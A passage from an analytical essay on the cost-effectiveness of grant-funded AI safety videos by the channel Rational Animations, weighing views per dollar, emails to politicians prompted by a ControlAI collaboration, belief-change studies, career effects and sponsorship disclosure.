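Austin and Abramovitch measured average cost, but acknowledged that a donor should care more about what the next dollar will buy. For Rational Animations, the next dollar could buy more or less than the average. The early grants paid for people to learn, and a trained team might now get more from each dollar, but the studio has also become much more expensive to run. At the average cost of $96,000, a typical recent video with 244,000 views gets about 2.5 views per dollar, half of Dickens's figure for the whole channel. The comparison is a little unfair because recent videos are still gaining views and the channel-wide figure includes hits, but it gives no reason to think that new funding buys more views per dollar than earlier funding did.

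Another commenter, Lucia, noted that a video has one upfront cost and may find viewers for years. There is good evidence that Rational Animations' videos do. In April 2025, vidIQ put the channel's upload rate at zero per week, yet it was still getting about 10,000 views a day. A year of views at that rate adds about 3 viewer-minutes per dollar ever spent, at almost no further cost. A snapshot leaves out this benefit, but the channel would need more than 30 years at that rate to reach Mox's average of 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, and other channels' videos keep finding viewers too.

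The host of *Doom Debates* made a related complaint, that a snapshot penalises young channels that have spent money to grow but haven't grown yet. That applies less to Rational Animations, which had been taking grants for over four years. The snapshot may even have overstated the performance of *AI in Context*, whose score rested on a single hit. Chana Messinger, who works on that channel, warned readers to expect its next video to do less well. That video has had about 2.7 million views, down from 8.9 million for the first, but still about eleven times as many as a typical recent Rational Animations video.

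### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how far the channel's viewer-minutes per dollar move when one assumption changes, starting from the April 2025 figures.

| Assumption | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| 33% watch-through, $4,395,132 cost | 20 |
| Leave out the Game of Life video | about 15 |
| Count only the $3,220,355 in publicly listed grants | 27 |
| Use the 48% watch-through that Miles's data implies | 29 |
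| Every viewer watches to the end | 60 |

Even the last case, which is impossible, reaches only half of Mox's average. Starting from the 25 to 28 that Dickens's scores imply would raise it to about 85 at most, still well below that average. We can therefore be fairly confident that Rational Animations gets less attention per dollar than most of its peers, but more than advertising would.

The quality-adjusted comparison is much less secure, because it depends on an untested judgement about the viewers. If Rational Animations' audience were scored 12, as Miles's is, the channel would reach 120 to 170 QAVM per dollar, around the bottom of the range for good channels. A funder who thinks 12 is right could reasonably keep paying for the videos. A funder who accepts the score of 4 would need another reason, such as evidence that these viewers are unusually likely to change their minds or act on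 what they watch.

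## Whether viewers change their minds or act

Open Philanthropy funded the videos hoping that more people would work on catastrophic risks or support that work, which view counts don't measure. Austin has pointed out that an AI safety video can be useful in at least three ways. It can introduce people to the subject, persuade them to act (change career, donate, write to a politician), or inform people already in the field. These effects appear at very different speeds. A viewer may email a politician the same day, but someone who first hears of AI alignment from a cartoon at 16 may start working on it ten years later and have forgotten the cartoon.

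Rational Animations mostly makes introductory videos, though a few of its more technical explainers may be useful to people in the field. The only evidence about whether viewers acted on a particular video concerns the one it made with ControlAI.

### Emails to politicians

On 30 May 2025, four weeks after Rational Animations released the ControlAI video, a much smaller channel called Siliconversations released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*. The trick was to email your political representatives about AI risk with a tool ControlAI had built. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi wrote that the Siliconversations video had led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. After talking to people at ControlAI and Rational Animations, he believed the Rational Animations video had led to far fewer emails, despite its 1.4 million views.

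If 2.5% of the 1.4 million views had led to an email, there would have been 35,000 emails. If there were actually fewer than 2,000, the rate was under 0.15%, at least 17 times lower.

Judging by ControlAI's own figures, 35,000 looks like a very high bar. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Andrea Miotti counts more than 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026, and 14 videos made with outside creators. Miotti doesn't break the messages down by video. Even if the 14 videos had prompted every message, they would have averaged only about 11,400 each, and many messages presumably came from ControlAI's mailing list.

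About 30,000 people sent those 160,000 messages, or more than five each. If that ratio also held for Siliconversations, the 2,000 emails came from fewer than 400 people, equal to about 0.5% of views. That is still impressive for a YouTube video, but well below one viewer in 40.

The comparison is also unfair to Rational Animations in some ways. Siliconversations made its whole video about sending the email and was, in Trazzi's word, "relentless" about it. Rational Animations spent nearly all of its video on the argument, and its closing appeal, according to the script in *RA x ControlAI video*, never asked viewers to email anyone. Viewers had to follow the link to ControlAI's website, find the tool and decide to use it, and those outside the US and UK may have had nobody to write to. Trazzi's account of the result is also second-hand and includes no figures.

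It is reasonable to conclude that video makers who want emails should ask for them, but not that Rational Animations' viewers are unusually passive.

The emails themselves may have little effect. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis on the EA Forum, reports that ControlAI's UK subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, and estimates that these led about five to ten parliamentarians to sign its campaign statement. At that British rate of one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, the Siliconversations emails would produce one or two signatures. More than 110 UK lawmakers support the campaign, probably most of them because of meetings, since Miotti reports that about half of the lawmakers briefed by ControlAI go on to support it.

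ControlAI also got an audience it could not have reached alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total.

Trazzi proposed to put action at the centre of Austin and Abramovitch's measure, by replacing minutes watched with the rate at which viewers do what a video asks:

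Quality-adjusted views = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful calls to action per view

Views multiplied by actions per view equals the number of actions, so the formula counts actions and weights them by the quality scores. Any video that doesn't ask viewers to do anything scores zero, however many people it introduces to the subject. Trazzi said the approach might be "a bit short-sighted", because some videos are the first step in a career change that takes years.

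Trazzi also suggested giving extra credit for scarce types of video and for original ideas. He reasoned that someone who has already seen several videos about one scenario will learn more from a new story than from another retelling. Credit for originality would probably hurt Rational Animations, which has often adapted other people's writing. But Trazzi also thought that people need to meet these arguments many times before they fully understand them, which is a point in favour of retelling.

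### Tests of belief change

The best-known experiments on whether AI risk media change minds come from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such risks. Alexia Georgiadis ran the first round with 500 American and Dutch adults (Otto 2023, *Paper Summary*). Each person answered the same questions before and after watching or reading one of ten items. The questions included which three events were most likely to cause human extinction within a century and how likely AI was to do so.

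Afterwards, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, and this share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos did better than articles, but there were only three: one of Elon Musk's warnings, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN segment that one reader thought was especially effective. With so few videos, the advantage may come from the particular ones chosen rather than the format.

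In April 2023, the Observatory's follow-up study tested seven more items on 350 Americans. These were clips and articles from CNN, CNBC, *The Economist*, *Time* and Fox News. Between about 30% and 52% of participants ranked AI higher among extinction risks afterwards, and average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. Longer videos and outlets that participants trusted more had slightly larger effects.

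Neither round included a Rational Animations video, and the results are hard to apply to the channel. No comparison group watched something unrelated. After watching a clip about AI killing everyone, some people will mention AI when asked what might cause human extinction because it is fresh in their minds, or because they have guessed what the researchers want to hear. The first study didn't test how long the effect lasts, though Otto cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. Peter Wildeford, commenting on Otto's summary, warned that people on Prolific, the site that supplied the participants, are more liberal and more educated than the public.

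A paid panel is also a poor stand-in for the channel's audience. Participants in the first study trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels, which suggests that strangers might respond less to a cartoon than to CNN. Subscribers presumably trust the channel, but many may already agree with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed a similarly self-selected audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI. Among the 89 attendees who answered surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development went unimpeded. An audience like that has much less room to become more worried than a random panel does.

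One commenter on the ControlAI video rejected its claim that AI might wipe people out for the same reason people wiped out other species, and thought a very intelligent system trained on human writing would more likely be conscientious. Others replied that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system can be very intelligent and still not care about people. The commenter still disagreed after several exchanges. One commenter is weak evidence of how a video with 1.4 million views was received, but the video spends hardly any time on this objection, and other sceptical viewers may have raised it too.

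Worry also doesn't automatically lead to action. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation based on a study of 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message did the most to raise people's sense of the risk, but showing that regulation could work seemed to matter even more than fear in building support for it. The ControlAI video is much stronger on the danger than on the remedy. It has one short passage on stopping or slowing down, and doesn't explain how a government would do either.

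Text may introduce people to AI risk for less money. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of readers said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risks after reading a three-minute article, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Readers judged their own change, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the Observatory's results. An article also needs an audience, which is much of what a popular channel provides.

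Public opinion on AI risk has shifted a lot, independently of any single video. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tracks the share of Americans who name AI, unprompted, among the three most likely causes of extinction. It was 7% in December 2022, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026. The samples are small, about 300 people, and the Observatory doesn't put much weight on the exact level. It attributes the rise partly to faster AI progress and heavy media coverage. Anyone who surveyed Rational Animations' subscribers today and found them more worried than in 2022 would have to subtract this large general trend before crediting the channel.

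### Careers

There seems to be no public list of viewers who went on to work on these risks, which would be the most useful evidence for a funder that wants more people to do so. The survey behind Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for outreach projects came too early, since the channel was only five months old when the call appeared. Abramovitch's later poll found a few people whose careers began with Miles's videos, but no published record shows which other channels people mentioned. Rational Animations doesn't seem to be listed as an influence in any other survey of people in AI safety.

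People might also credit Miles with some of the channel's influence, because he narrates its videos. Trazzi's impression is that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels, which makes it even harder to credit any one channel with a viewer's choice of career.

The grants could be worth the money even if they led very few people to work on AI safety, so the lack of evidence is weaker grounds for pessimism than it may seem. If, for illustration, a funder would pay $100,000 for each additional person working in the field, the channel's $4.4 million would have to produce 44 of them, or one for every 520,000 views it had by April 2025. No survey of ordinary viewers would detect an effect that rare. It would be better to ask several hundred people who recently entered the field what they had watched beforehand and whether they would have joined anyway.

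Shorter-term evidence should be easier to get. Trazzi suggested that ControlAI publish how much extra website traffic each collaboration brought, and that 80,000 Hours check whether a careers video by Miles had led more people to seek its advice. For Rational Animations, the number of people who visited ControlAI's website from the May 2025 video, and the number of those who joined its mailing list, would be much more informative than the missing email count. ControlAI probably has at least some of these figures.

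### Disclosure and independence

Viewers of the ControlAI video learn of the group's support only after hearing the whole argument, and they have to read the LessWrong announcement to learn that the group also contributed to the script. Neither the video nor the announcement uses the word "sponsor". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an unnamed "paid YouTube collaboration" with ControlAI in 2025 had 1.6 million views. This could well be the Rational Animations video, which had 1.4 million by September of that year, but ControlAI worked with many creators.

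The script's closing thanks don't mention Open Philanthropy, which had paid for much more of the studio's work. Open Philanthropy's grants are public, but viewers would need to know to look for them. It is unclear whether any other video credits Open Philanthropy.

The channel was making videos about AI risk well before ControlAI supported it, so the group's money probably did not change the channel's opinions. The money more plausibly affected which video the channel made next and whose website it recommended.

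Most published criticism of the money behind AI risk videos is aimed at people other than Rational Animations. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The blog fromjason.xyz attacked videos by the popular science presenter Hank Green and called the groups behind their message "lobbying firms cosplaying academic nonprofits". It said their real effect would be to kill open-source AI and leave the technology with a few billionaires.

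One version of this charge involves Rational Animations' main funder. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and that industry-backed political groups accuse the AI safety movement of promoting regulation that would favour it. Coefficient Giving declined to comment for the article. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but saw "a real risk" that many are too close to those companies to propose anything that would hurt them. The ControlAI video doesn't fit well with the theory that Moskovitz's money buys favours for Anthropic, since stopping or slowing AI development would hurt Anthropic too.

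Green replied that he wants his viewers to hear a range of views. He had accepted ControlAI's sponsorship although he leaned towards the opinion that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Rational Animations can't really make that defence, because it openly takes a side.

*Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, offers a better defence, arguing that grants are normal for educators. Government departments, foundations and companies have long paid for American children's television on topics they want children to understand, and few people object, because the presenters are teaching settled facts. Journalists and critics need stricter rules because their audiences come for independent judgement.

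Rational Animations does both kinds of work. Its Clever Hans video is close to children's television, but the forecast that the default path of AI development ends in extinction is contested, and viewers have more reason to ask who paid for it. The channel's main safeguard seems to be internal. Its writer says scripts and storyboards go through several rounds of feedback, and that the team tries hard to make everything true and not misleading.

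A channel that lived on advertising would also face pressure on its judgement. Drew Spartz told an audience of creators that his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. He said the video then got 10 million views. A studio that lives on grants has less need to change titles to attract viewers, unless its funders start paying by the view.
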